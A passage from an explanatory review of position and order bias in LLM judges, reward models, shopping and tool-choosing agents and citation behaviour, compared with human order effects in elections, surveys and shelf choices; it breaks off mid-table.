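Fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to verdicts averaged over both orders also distorts the results, though usually only slightly. Suppose the bonus is 2, X leads Y by 1, and Y leads Z by 1. Averaged over both orders, X beats Y 61% of the time, and Y beats Z equally often. From these figures, the model predicts that X beats Z 71% of the time, but the true average is 74%. No single set of scores fits all three averages, although the ranking is still correct.

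DIAL uses one constant bonus per judge, but Yin and colleagues found that the favoured position can change with the quality of the options. If a system appears first more often than second, some of this variation could affect its score. The equation also has no term for ties, and one score per system can't represent a judge that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

*BayesJudge* estimates a separate preference and a separate chance of a tie for each pair, one position bias per judge, and the error patterns of each human rater. Its estimates correspond to a bonus of about −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where a negative number favours the second answer. If two summaries were equally good and the judge had to choose, Haiku would pick the first about 1% of the time and GPT-4o-mini about 24%.

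These estimates may be too close to zero. In a simulation with a known bias of 2.0 on the study's scale, the method estimated 1.40. One likely cause is the method's starting assumption that biases are usually small.

Including the order term improved the model's predictions of verdicts and human ratings that were not used to fit it. On SummEval, it raised the average probability that the model gave to the actual results by about 14%.

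Neither method makes the judge agree with people. When *BayesJudge* combined GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with human ratings, it predicted the ratings of a held-out expert 65% of the time, up from 44% with human ratings alone. For crowdworkers, adding the verdicts lowered accuracy from 69% to 42%. DIAL treats disagreement with people as a separate problem and uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the judges' scores. It assumes that human preferences follow patterns the judges share, so people need to supply only enough comparisons to weight those patterns.

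### The order of score levels

A tester could avoid pairs by asking the judge to score one answer at a time, often with a rubric that describes what each score from 1 to 5 means. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that the judge is still choosing from a list. They tested six open-weight judges, showing the five score levels in ten orders so that each level appeared twice in every position. Each description kept its number when it moved, so a preference for a high or low score could not be mistaken for a preference for a position.

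Without position bias, each position should receive 20% of the choices. The table shows the results on SummEval. The last column gives the share of articles whose best summary changed when results were averaged over all ten orders instead of taken from the usual order alone.

| Judge | First-listed level | Last-listed level | Best summary changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.8% | 16.8% | 41% |
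| gpt-oss-120b | 20.3% | 21.1% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 33% |

When scores are listed in the usual order from 1 to 5, a preference for the last position favors high scores. Gemma-3-27B should therefore give scores that are too high, and gpt-oss-20b scores that are too low, at least when they are uncertain.

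Across three datasets, averaging scores over ten orders instead of using only the usual order changed the best response on 15% to 41% of the prompts. Position bias may not explain all of these changes, because they were common even for gpt-oss-120b, which had almost no overall lean. With only five possible scores and four responses, the usual order must often produce ties for first place, and averaging breaks those ties by giving fractional scores.

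Averaging scores over different orders brought them closer to human ratings in eight of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mainly for the most biased judges. Averaging over three orders gave about 70% of the gain, while repeating the usual order ten times gave 8%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect, but giving them two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

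When a judge scores several qualities in one prompt, such as coherence and fluency, the order in which they are listed also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues found a significant effect in 58 of 60 tests. For Qwen3.5-9B, moving a quality within the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points on the five-point scale. Padolsey found that scores for clarity were about 3.5% lower when clarity came last. A tester can avoid this effect by asking about each quality in a separate prompt, although the scores may then change for other reasons. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when it scored only clarity, but 4 when it scored other qualities as well.

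### Reward models and the position of the answer

Reward models give each response a numerical score, which developers use to train other models. They score responses one at a time, so they can't favour the first of two. But if the user's question lists options, the score can depend on where the chosen option appears in that list.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for position bias. They moved the correct option through the list and checked how often each model scored the correct response highest. They ran one version with the options lettered A to D and another with the options in a sentence without letters, where the response named one of them. The table gives the results in percentage points.

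| Reward model | Lettered, school maths | Lettered, MMLU | No letters, school maths | No letters, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 15.0 | 37.2 | 19.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 3.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 0.8 | 24.3 | 1.8 |

(The lettered columns give the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions. The others give the gap in accuracy between the first and last positions.)

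DeBERTa, a model from 2023, favoured the last option, while the four newer models favoured the first option over the last. The large gaps without letters show that position affects the choice even when the options have no labels. A model can score well on a benchmark and still have this bias. Skywork-Llama-8B led the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, yet had a gap of 24 points on maths questions without letters.

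Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias by estimating which directions in a model's final internal vector encoded the position of the chosen option, then subtracting them before the model computed its score. For DeBERTa, this cut the spread on lettered maths questions from 27.7 to 4.3 points. For Skywork-Llama-8B, that spread did not change, and the gap on questions without letters fell only from 24.3 to 19.1 points.

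### How the bias could enter training

In reinforcement learning, the reward model's scores determine which responses become more likely. Suppose a prompt lists four options and the reward model adds a small bonus for naming the first one. When the reward model can't identify the best option, responses that name the first tend to score highest. The best option changes from prompt to prompt, but the bonus always goes to the first, so the trained model could learn to pick the first option when it can't identify the best one.

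Fein and colleagues raise this possibility, but they measured the bias only in reward models, not in models trained with them. They also note that developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions. The effect is plausible, but its size is unknown.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* lists position bias among the weaknesses of training on feedback from AI models. The model being trained never sees the order in which the judge read the two responses, so it can't learn the judge's preference for one position. But if the judge favours the first response and one source's responses always come first, training pushes the model towards that source's style. If the order is random, the bias mostly adds noise.

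That noise can be severe. Suppose the better response has a scaled advantage of 1.0, so an unbiased judge would pick it 73% of the time. If the order is random and the judge has the bonus of −4.7 estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5, it would pick the better response only 51% of the time. Its verdicts would then give the model being trained almost no information about which response is better.

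## Agents that choose products, tools and sources

A judge model reads both answers before it picks one. An agent, meaning a language model that takes steps on its own such as searching, clicking and buying, often chooses from a list it hasn't read in full. An online shop, a search engine or a registry of software tools decides which items appear and in what order. The agent may then open only some of them before it chooses, so order can matter twice:

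P(item chosen) = P(item inspected) × P(item chosen, given that the agent inspected it)

Suppose two products are equally good. The agent always opens the first one listed and opens the second 60% of the time. If it has read both, it buys each half the time, and if it has read only the first, it buys the first. The first product then gets 40% + 30% = 70% of the sales, although the agent has no preference for either position once it has read both. Repeating only the final choice in both orders would not fix this, because 40% of the time the agent has not read about the second product.

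Order can also be informative, since search engines put relevant pages first. To measure position bias, researchers therefore have to make the order independent of quality.

### Eight products in a grid

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues broke that link with ACES, a mock online shop that shows an agent eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products between trials, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added badges at random. They then fitted a conditional logit model, which extends the additive model to more than two options. The model adds separate terms for row, column, badges, price, rating and reviews to score each product, then uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities.

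The table shows what the fitted position terms imply for eight products that are otherwise identical. Without position bias, every cell would be 12.5%.

| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
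| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

All three models favor the top row, which gets 77% of Sonnet 4's choices, 74% of GPT-4.1's and 59% of Gemini's. Their column biases differ. GPT-4.1 chooses from the top-left corner far more often than from any other position, but Sonnet 4 chooses from it slightly less often than an unbiased model would.

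Position still affected the agents' choices when they received the products as a plain text list, like a shop's data feed. Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 now favoured the first product and Gemini the third, so Sonnet 4's preference for the middle of the top row depended on the layout. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect in either format.

Because the equation includes price, each advantage can also be stated as the price increase that would cancel it. For Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score, and each unit of the logarithm of price subtracts 1.623. A product in the top row could therefore cost about 2.1 times as much (e^(1.224/1.623)) before the advantage disappeared.

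| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |

The largest figures are rough because they assume the equation holds for very large price changes. The effect of position looks more modest when compared with that of ratings. Being in the top row affects Sonnet 4's choices about as much as an extra quarter of a rating point, compared with an eighth of a point for GPT-4.1 and a sixteenth for Gemini.

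Besbes and colleagues later tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Agents had become better at simple tasks with one clearly best product, but strong position effects remained and differed between providers and between versions of a model. An update could sharply change how often an agent bought each product even when the catalogue stayed the same. Sellers may therefore have to find out again which position an agent favours after a new release.

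### When position hides the value of a badge

ACES derives its price equivalents from a fitted equation, whereas *A Cue's Hidden Price* measures them directly. The agent chooses between two matched products, one of which has an added sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts." The researchers raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, and recorded the lowest premium at which the agent chose it no more than half the time. Each product appeared first in half the trials.

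This method shows differences that don't appear in choice rates. In six of the tests, agents chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price premium that cancelled this advantage ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

A strong position bias can still make this measurement fail, just as it can hide a preference when testers average choices over both orders. If a sentence is worth 10% of the price and being listed first is worth 15%, an agent that always takes the higher total picks whichever product comes first, so the measured value of the sentence is zero instead of 10%. The researchers left Llama 3.1 8B out of their comparisons between models because position drove so many of its choices.

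### Smaller effects in other shops

In other tests, order affected most agents much less. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) tested recommendations from lists of hotels. On average, the models recommended a hotel in second position 2.1 percentage points less often than one in first position, and a hotel in fifth position 3.7 points less often. If a model recommends one hotel from each list of five, these differences mean it picks the first about 22% of the time and the last about 19%.

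The average again hides large differences. Most models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. (The researchers had planned to separate the effect of position from that of the letters labelling the hotels, but the models didn't return the probabilities this required.)

The hotel results are closer to the song results in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, where most models spread their choices almost evenly over the list. The studies use different models, layouts and products, so it is unclear which of these explains why the hotel and song results differ from those in ACES. The results probably also depend on how close the options are in value, as they do in simpler choices.

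### Looking at a listing and choosing it

Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, separately studied which listings shopping agents inspect and which they choose. They ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models at different levels of reasoning effort, and compared the results with field data on people. The agents inspected more listings than people did, and rank had less effect on which ones they inspected. Lower-ranked listings still got less attention, but unlike people, the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the ranking.

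At the choice stage, position effects occurred mostly in sessions with low reasoning effort. Some models chose middle listings less often, and higher effort reduced this tendency in every model that showed it. The same shopping model can therefore show more or less position bias depending on a setting that its developer or user controls and may lower to save money. Written reasoning had more mixed effects on exam questions and portfolios, so the result may not carry over to other tasks.

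Position bias in which listings an agent opens is hard to separate from position bias in which product it then chooses. An agent may open the second listing only when the first is a poor match. In sessions where it opens both, the first product would then be worse than average, and the agent would appear to favour the second position even if it had no such preference. Randomising the order of the listings doesn't solve this, because the agent still decides whether to open the second one.

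One way to avoid the problem is to give the agent every product page at the start. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did this with ABxLab, a system that changes a web page before the agent reads it. Each of 17 agents had two products open in separate browser tabs and had to put the better one in the cart. The agents read the text of the pages, wrote out their reasoning and kept short notes between steps. The order effect here is the advantage of the product the agent views first.

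The researchers used 50 pairs of products from the same category. In further experiments they chose pairs with equal ratings, then changed the pages so the prices were equal too. They also added persuasive lines such as "This product is a best seller!" to one product at a time. For comparison, 30 people each made 50 of the same choices. The table shows how much each advantage raised the chance that a person would choose a product.

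| Advantage | Effect on people's choices |
|---|---|
| Viewed first | 4 points |
| Higher rating | 5 points |
| Lower price | 9.4 points |
| Persuasive line | 9.9 points |

The agents' effects were often 3 to 10 times as large as the human effects, and the largest exceeded 90 points. That maximum covers all four kinds of advantage, so it isn't a measure of the order effect alone. The human figures come from a small group of paid participants who were not spending their own money. If some of them answered carelessly, all four human effects would look smaller than they are in real shopping.

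Cherep and colleagues also found that agents treated stated preferences, such as a tight budget, almost as hard rules. Clear instructions about what matters should therefore leave fewer close choices in which order could affect the result. In ACES, however, telling agents to ignore position and prioritise price made them much more sensitive to price but still left some position bias.

### Tools that do the same job

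Agents also choose among software tools that they can call to complete a task, such as weather or translation services. A typical system first retrieves a short list of relevant tools from a large registry. It then puts their names, descriptions and parameters into the prompt, and the model picks one. The model sees every tool on the short list, but a tool's name or description may influence the choice for reasons unrelated to how well the tool works.

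Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (*BIASBUSTERS*, 2025) built ten groups of five tools that do the same job, and wrote 100 requests per group that any of the five could handle. Each model received every request five times, with the tools in a different rotation each time. An unbiased model would choose each tool, and each position, 20% of the time.

They measured the departure from that ideal with the total variation distance:

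δ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

K is the number of tools, here five, and Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to tool i. The result is the share of choices that would have to move to other tools for all tools to be chosen equally often. Replacing tools with positions in the formula gives a separate measure of position bias.

| Model | Unevenness across tools | Unevenness across positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
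| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.249 | 0.504 |

About half of DeepSeek-V3.2's choices would have to move to other positions for every position to be chosen equally often. If all the excess choices were in the first position, it would receive about 70% of the total. Blankenstein and colleagues report that models tended either to keep choosing one tool or to favour those listed early.

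In most groups of tools, the models' choices were either much more uneven across tools than across positions, or the reverse. The researchers conclude that models rely more on position when no tool clearly dominates, which fits the pattern in choices between portfolios. However, part of this trade-off results from the design of the experiment. A model that always picks the same tool scores 0.8 for tools and exactly 0 for positions, because the rotations put that tool in every position equally often. A low position score can therefore mean that the model preferred one tool too strongly for the order to change its choice.

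The combined score, which averages the two, is harder to interpret because a model that always picks the same tool and a model that always picks the first position would both score 0.4. GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to that, at 0.377, and Qwen3 235B scored lowest, at 0.249.

The preferences for particular tools came mainly from the text describing them. The strongest predictor the researchers found was how closely a tool's description matched the request, and small changes to descriptions could shift the choices. Familiarity also had an effect, as further training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens filled with information about a single tool strengthened its bias towards that provider. None of these explanations accounted for all of the behaviour.

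Shuffling the tool list before each request would even out the effect of position over many requests, but it would not change the preference for particular tools. Blankenstein and colleagues therefore propose filtering the list down to the tools that can do the job, then picking one of those at random. In their tests, this greatly reduced both kinds of bias, and the filter kept most of the tools that could complete the task.

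The remedy suits tools that are interchangeable. If one of five weather services is slow or often fails, picking at random still sends it a fifth of the requests, whereas a good chooser would avoid it. The filter could also rule out tools on price or reliability, but then it would need the same testing as the choice it replaces.

### Why citation rates exaggerate the effect of rank

When an agent answers a question from the web, it also chooses which pages to cite. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) recorded how a GPT-5.4 agent answered 129 everyday questions. Each search returned five pages with their text. The table shows how often the agent cited pages that first appeared at each rank.

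| Rank in the search results | Share of pages cited |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1% |
| 2 | 66.0% |
| 3 | 54.0% |
| 4 | 49.8% |
| 5 | 42.8% |

The 42.3-point gap between the first and fifth pages could reflect the search engine's ranking rather than a strong preference for early results. If the search engine put useful pages first more often, an agent that ignored order and cited only useful pages could produce the same table.

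To separate the two explanations, Selvam and Ghosh looked for pairs of pages that came from the same search and supported the same fact. They kept one pair per question, 113 in all, without looking at the pages' ranks or whether the agent had cited them. Then they swapped the two pages' positions in the recorded conversation and had GPT-5.4 write the final answer again. They changed nothing else except the wording of one page, which a separate part of the experiment varied.

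Putting a page above its rival raised its chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.9). This result was significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after correction for the 16 secondary tests that included it (p = 0.35). In a follow-up with 56 other pairs, the estimated effect was exactly zero (95% confidence interval −5.4 to 5.4).

The 42.3 and 7.9 points measure slightly different things, so they don't show that order explains 7.9 of the 42.3 points and quality the rest. The first figure compares opposite ends of the list, while most of the swaps behind the second moved a page by fewer places. In the ten pairs that swapped the first and last results, the effect was 30 points, which might suggest that longer moves have larger effects. But ten pairs are very few, and the follow-up included nine swaps of the same length with an effect close to zero.

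Chance also makes single comparisons unreliable. When the researchers generated answers again from identical conversations, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed. A publisher whose page gains a citation after moving up one place therefore has little evidence that the move caused it.

This experiment is good evidence that raw citation rates overstate position bias, but it replayed only the final answer. The order of results in the original searches may have influenced what the agent searched for next, which the replay can't show. The agent also received the text of all five pages, so it didn't have to decide which ones to open. An agent that must click on results could depend more on rank.

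Pages also compete less for citations than products do for purchases. The agent can cite both pages in a pair, and its answers typically cited six different pages, so it seldom had to use order to break a tie. A page's formatting had a clearer effect than its rank. Pages rewritten with headings and lists instead of plain paragraphs received half a citation more per answer, and this difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

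*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) has the same limitation as the raw rates, because it observes searches without changing the order of the results. It uses AUC to measure how well rank predicts citation. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cited page ranks above a randomly chosen uncited one, so 0.5 means rank doesn't predict citation. The score was 0.561 for ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and 0.623 for ChatGPT 5.5 Instant. The newer model may favor early results more, or its search may be better at putting useful pages first. Pages ranked below 15th were still cited 24% of the time by the older model and 19% by the newer one.

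Sales records from a shop would raise the same difficulty, since good products tend to be near the top. Some studies of human shoppers avoid it by using data from sites that randomized the order of products. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) uses data from the travel site Expedia, which showed hotels in random order in about 30% of search sessions. Shops could run the same kind of experiment on agents.

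### Who gains from controlling the order

A position bias has market value when someone can sell or arrange the positions. In ACES, a "Sponsored" badge made agents slightly less likely to choose a product, but paying for placement can also move the product to a better position. The table uses the fitted equation to calculate the combined effect for a product that starts in the bottom row, where the agent chooses it 10% of the time, with everything else held fixed.

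| Model | Badge only | Badge and a move to the top row |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 11% |

Paid placement would be worth a lot with two of these agents and almost nothing with the third. The best column also differs between agents, so a seller who paid for the top-left corner would get the best position for GPT-4.1 but a mediocre one for Sonnet 4. To set the right price, the shop would need to know which agents visited, and it might have to change that price whenever a model was updated.

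An agent's preference for products listed early harms the shopper when the seller of a worse product can pay for the top position. If the shop lists its best products first, the same preference leads the agent towards them.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) explores this in a simulation of one platform, six sellers and one shopping agent, none of which is a language model. The agent is a formula that scores each product on its quality and price, plus bonuses for early positions, badges and persuasive descriptions. Affonso set the sizes of these bonuses partly from the ACES results. The platform learns by trial and error how much weight to give sellers' bids when it ranks products, and the sellers learn how much to bid and how heavily to optimise their descriptions.

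The outcome is consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price. The baseline is a platform that ranks products by quality, with sellers that don't manipulate their descriptions.

| Who learns | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

When only the sellers learned, shoppers ended up slightly better off, because the platform still ranked by quality and the better sellers could afford to invest more in their descriptions. When the platform learned too, low-quality sellers could buy the early positions. Affonso calls the combined result "vertical tacit collusion", because the platform and the sellers harm shoppers together without communicating.

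In a further test, Affonso fixed the weight that the platform's ranking gave to bids and let only the sellers learn. The sellers' behaviour helped shoppers at every weight up to two thirds but greatly harmed them when the platform ranked by bids alone. Based on this simulation, the platform's ranking rule is the main thing to regulate.

The mechanism is plausible, but the 37.1% comes from a simulation and doesn't estimate harm in any real market. Position bias alone produced a loss of 29.4%. Affonso describes its dominance as a finding, but the model assumes position effects 8 to 10 times as large as the differences in quality and price, which nearly guarantees a large role for position. A platform would have much less bias to exploit in agents like the nearly neutral ones in the hotel study, or those that Wadi and Ma ran at high reasoning effort.

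Sellers can also gain an earlier position by replying quickly. Affonso cites *Magentic Marketplace*, a study in which shopping agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, giving fast replies an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as that of better quality. Sellers who can afford faster systems would gain in such a market even though no one sets the order.

Tool providers gain when models pick their tools, especially if customers pay per request. Blankenstein and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and the largest Qwen3 model mostly preferred the same tools, so using several models wouldn't necessarily spread business across more providers. If a registry lists its tools in a fixed order, providers near the top could gain from every model that favours early positions. If the list is alphabetical, a provider might choose a name that comes early in it.

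Ranking by popularity can make an early lead grow, because each sale moves a product towards a position that brings more sales. In one part of the song study, the agents saw the songs sorted by popularity, with the number of recommendations for each. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* notes that position bias could explain some of the resulting concentration on a few songs. Position bias probably contributed little for most of the models, since they had shown little of it when the order was random.

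An agent's developer can remove some of the value of a paid position by shuffling the results before the model reads them. Shuffling is easy, but it discards any useful information in the ranking and can't restore products that the platform left off the page. Fetching more results would help recover those products, but Lin and colleagues found that models given long lists choose more from the front and make more mistakes. A shuffled list of 160 products would be fairer to sellers than a paid ranking, but the shopper might get a worse product than from a short list ranked by quality.

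## Comparison with order effects in people

Order also affects people's choices, which is why some election offices rotate candidates' names from one precinct to the next. But Yin and colleagues conclude that three of the biases they found in language models have no known human counterpart, which would make research on human choice of little help in predicting them. These are the preference for the middle of three options, the shift towards later options as quality falls, and the preference for particular names. The human evidence clearly contradicts their claim about the middle option and much of their claim about the shift towards later options.

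### The middle preference in people

When several items are identical, only their position can explain why people prefer one of them. Christenfeld's *Choices from Identical Options* (1995) found that when a supermarket product filled four rows of a shelf, 71% of purchases came from the middle two. People also avoided the ends when they picked a toilet stall or marked a box on a questionnaire. In Shaw and colleagues' *Centrality preferences in choices among similar options* (2000), people chose among three similar items or three chairs. Rodway, Schepman and Thoma's *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference* (2016) describes a study with nine products in a grid on a screen, and *The Psychologist*, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports one with rows of five items.

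| Choice | Share choosing the middle | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Four rows of one product | 71% (middle two rows) | 50% |
| Three highlighters or three surveys | 68% | 33% |
| Three chairs | 71% | 33% |
| Nine similar products in a grid | about 17% | 11% |
| Five items in a row | about 23% | 20% |

The effect therefore ranges from slight to very strong. It also appears when people choose between job candidates, the task Yin and colleagues gave their models. Rodway and colleagues cite Valenzuela and Raghubir (2009), who found that people favoured the candidate in the middle of a photograph. They explain this by people's belief that the best and most popular items are usually in the centre.

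Multiple-choice tests are the closest human parallel to a lettered list. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003) found in *Guess Where* that people guessing on single questions prefer the middle positions to the outer ones by up to 3 or 4 to 1. With four options, a ratio that high would put 75% to 80% of guesses on B and C. When Ovcharov hid the exam questions from models, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose B or C 88% of the time and Ministral 8B 70%, but Llama 3.1 8B only 7%. Some models therefore favor the middle options when guessing, much as people do, while others mostly avoid them.

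People sometimes prefer the ends of a list or sequence to the middle. In Christenfeld's studies, people choosing between equally long routes avoided the middle ones and liked the last one best. *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?* (Bar-Hillel, 2019) describes a study of menus, in the laboratory and in a real restaurant, in which people chose dishes and drinks slightly more often when they appeared at the beginning or end of the list.

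Bar-Hillel explains the difference by how people take in the options. They see identical boxes on a shelf all at once, and the middle ones attract more attention and are easier to reach. They have to read a menu item by item, and memory favours the first and last items. Test questions also have to be read, but there the guesser is trying to work out where someone has hidden the answer, and the ends seem too obvious. (The people who write the questions tend to hide correct answers in the middle too.)

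By this reasoning, someone who reads three résumés in turn should favour the first or last. Llama 3 8B did so, but GPT-4o-mini usually chose the middle one when the résumés were weaker. People's preference for the middle is well documented, though mostly in choices where they see all the options at once or guess where an answer is hidden.

### Good and bad options

In people, too, the favoured position can depend on how good the options are. Rodway and colleagues reanalysed data from an experiment in which people chose between three faces or three paintings shown side by side. When all three were good, 27% chose the left one, 45% the middle and 28% the right. When all three were bad, the figures were 24%, 29% and 47%. Each set of percentages is based on fewer than 100 choices, and both results are only moderately significant (p = 0.04 and p = 0.02). However, another study that Rodway and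 colleagues cite also found a preference for the middle with appealing artworks but not with unappealing ones.

As quality fell, people shifted towards later options, much as models do. People moved from the middle option to the last, while GPT-4o-mini moved from the first résumé to the middle one.

The effect of position can also depend on the question. In another experiment that Rodway and colleagues describe, people favoured the middle picture when asked which they liked most, but not when asked which they liked least. Rozado found a similar difference in models between decisions that help the person chosen and decisions that harm them.

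The pattern reverses when people see the options one after another. Li and Epley (2009), in *When the best appears to be saved for last*, tested this with paintings, singing auditions, jellybeans and faces. People tended to choose the last of several good options and the first of several bad ones. Li and Epley attribute this to fading memory, which makes earlier good options seem less good and earlier bad ones less bad.

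For pairs, psychologists have found the same pattern in people that Yin and colleagues found in models. Given two printed words, people tended to prefer the first of two pleasant things, such as an apple and a pear, and the second of two unpleasant ones, such as a headache and a stomach ache. A simple equation describes the effect when both options have the same value v:

advantage of the first option = (s₁ − s₂) × (v − r)

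Here s₁ and s₂ are the weights that people give to the first and second options, and r is a neutral reference point. If s₁ is larger than s₂, the same reversal occurs as in the earlier example, where the first option counted for 20% more with a model.

In people, however, this effect seems to depend on how they give their answer. The participants had chosen between statements such as "I like apple more than pear", which make the first item the subject of the comparison. When 168 students instead marked arrows pointing to the item they preferred, the two weights were equal and the effect disappeared. Yin and colleagues asked their models which colour was best, so the models may shift for a different reason.

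Some human studies report a quality-dependent shift in order effects, but not all do. Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, found that coming first helped even a negative option, in this case a criminal. They conclude that the first position does more than exaggerate how good or bad an option seems.

### Elections, surveys and search results

Elections provide large experiments on order with real consequences. In 1992, three Ohio counties rotated the candidates' names from precinct to precinct by moving the first name to the end of the list. Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, compared the votes across precincts in 118 races. They found a reliable order effect in 48% of the races, nearly always in favour of the candidate listed first, by an average of 2.5% of the vote. (As with the rotations that testers use on models, most candidates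 kept the same neighbours.)

The effect of ballot order was stronger when the ballot didn't show the candidates' parties, when the race had received little publicity and when no incumbent was running. It was also stronger in counties where voters knew less about politics. Voters, like models, seem to rely more on order when they have little other basis for choosing.

Even a small advantage from being listed first can decide a close race. Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, studied the 1998 Democratic primary in New York City, which also rotated the order of names. In 71 of 79 contests, candidates did better when listed first than in any other position. In seven of those 71, the advantage was larger than the winner's margin of victory.

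The size of the effect varies. According to MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects*, one study found that George W. Bush's share of the vote in California in 2000 was almost 10 percentage points higher when he was listed first than when he was listed last. In other states with different ballots, the difference was just under 2 points.

In the additive model, a rise from 50% to 52.5% corresponds to a bonus of 0.1. Most of the language models in the portfolio task had an average bonus several times as large. But the figure for voters is an average that includes many who know whom they support before they see the ballot, so the gap between undecided voters and language models is probably smaller.

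Survey researchers test for order effects by giving randomly chosen groups the same answer options in different orders. Krosnick and Alwin did this in *An evaluation of a cognitive theory of response-order effects in survey measurement* (1987), using a question about parental values in the 1984 General Social Survey, a large American survey. Respondents favoured options near the top of the list, and this tendency was stronger among people whom the researchers classed as less cognitively sophisticated.

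People tend to choose items near the top of a list they read, but the last items when an interviewer reads the list aloud, Duffy of the polling company MORI writes in *Response Order Effects*. As Didenko and colleagues point out, this rule doesn't carry over directly to language models. A model reads the options in order, like a listener, but can still draw on all of them when it answers, like someone holding a printed list. Didenko and colleagues also cite researchers who argue that the preference for early answers in questionnaires has little practical importance.

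Studies of search engines, including eye-tracking work by Joachims and colleagues (2005), also show that people prefer results near the top. But raw click counts can exaggerate the effect of rank, just as the citation rates of AI agents do.

### Comparing people and models on similar tasks

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* compared models with people choosing from lists of 48 unfamiliar songs. The human data came from the Music Lab, a 2006 online experiment. In one part, people saw the songs in a single column in random order, with no information about what others had chosen. They favoured songs near the top far more than most of the 13 models did. The paper suggests that people lack the mental resources to consider all 48 songs.

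The two groups didn't do the same task, though. People listened to songs and could stop whenever they liked, and in that experiment they sampled 3.6 on average. Each model had to pick exactly four titles and then read the lyrics. The researchers also gave every simulated listener an age, a country and two favourite genres, which may have led the models to prefer certain titles regardless of position. They call the human results a qualitative benchmark and say that a proper comparison would require people to do the models' version of the task.

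Comparing models with people shows that models don't always have the stronger position bias. Wadi and Ma's comparison of shopping agents with people also suggests this. In a long list, people may never look at the later options, whereas a model receives the whole list.

In 1946, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people form a better impression of someone when a list of adjectives describing them starts with the good ones. *On Psychology of AI* (Hämäläinen, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this effect, which depends on the order of words within a description rather than the order of the options. The test used 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same three good and three bad traits, but one description started with the good traits and the other with the bad. The models first chose which candidate to interview, then rated each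 candidate separately from 1 to 5.

| Model | Chose good traits first | Chose bad traits first | Rated good-first higher | Rated bad-first higher | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.5% | 31% | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.5% | 47.5% | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
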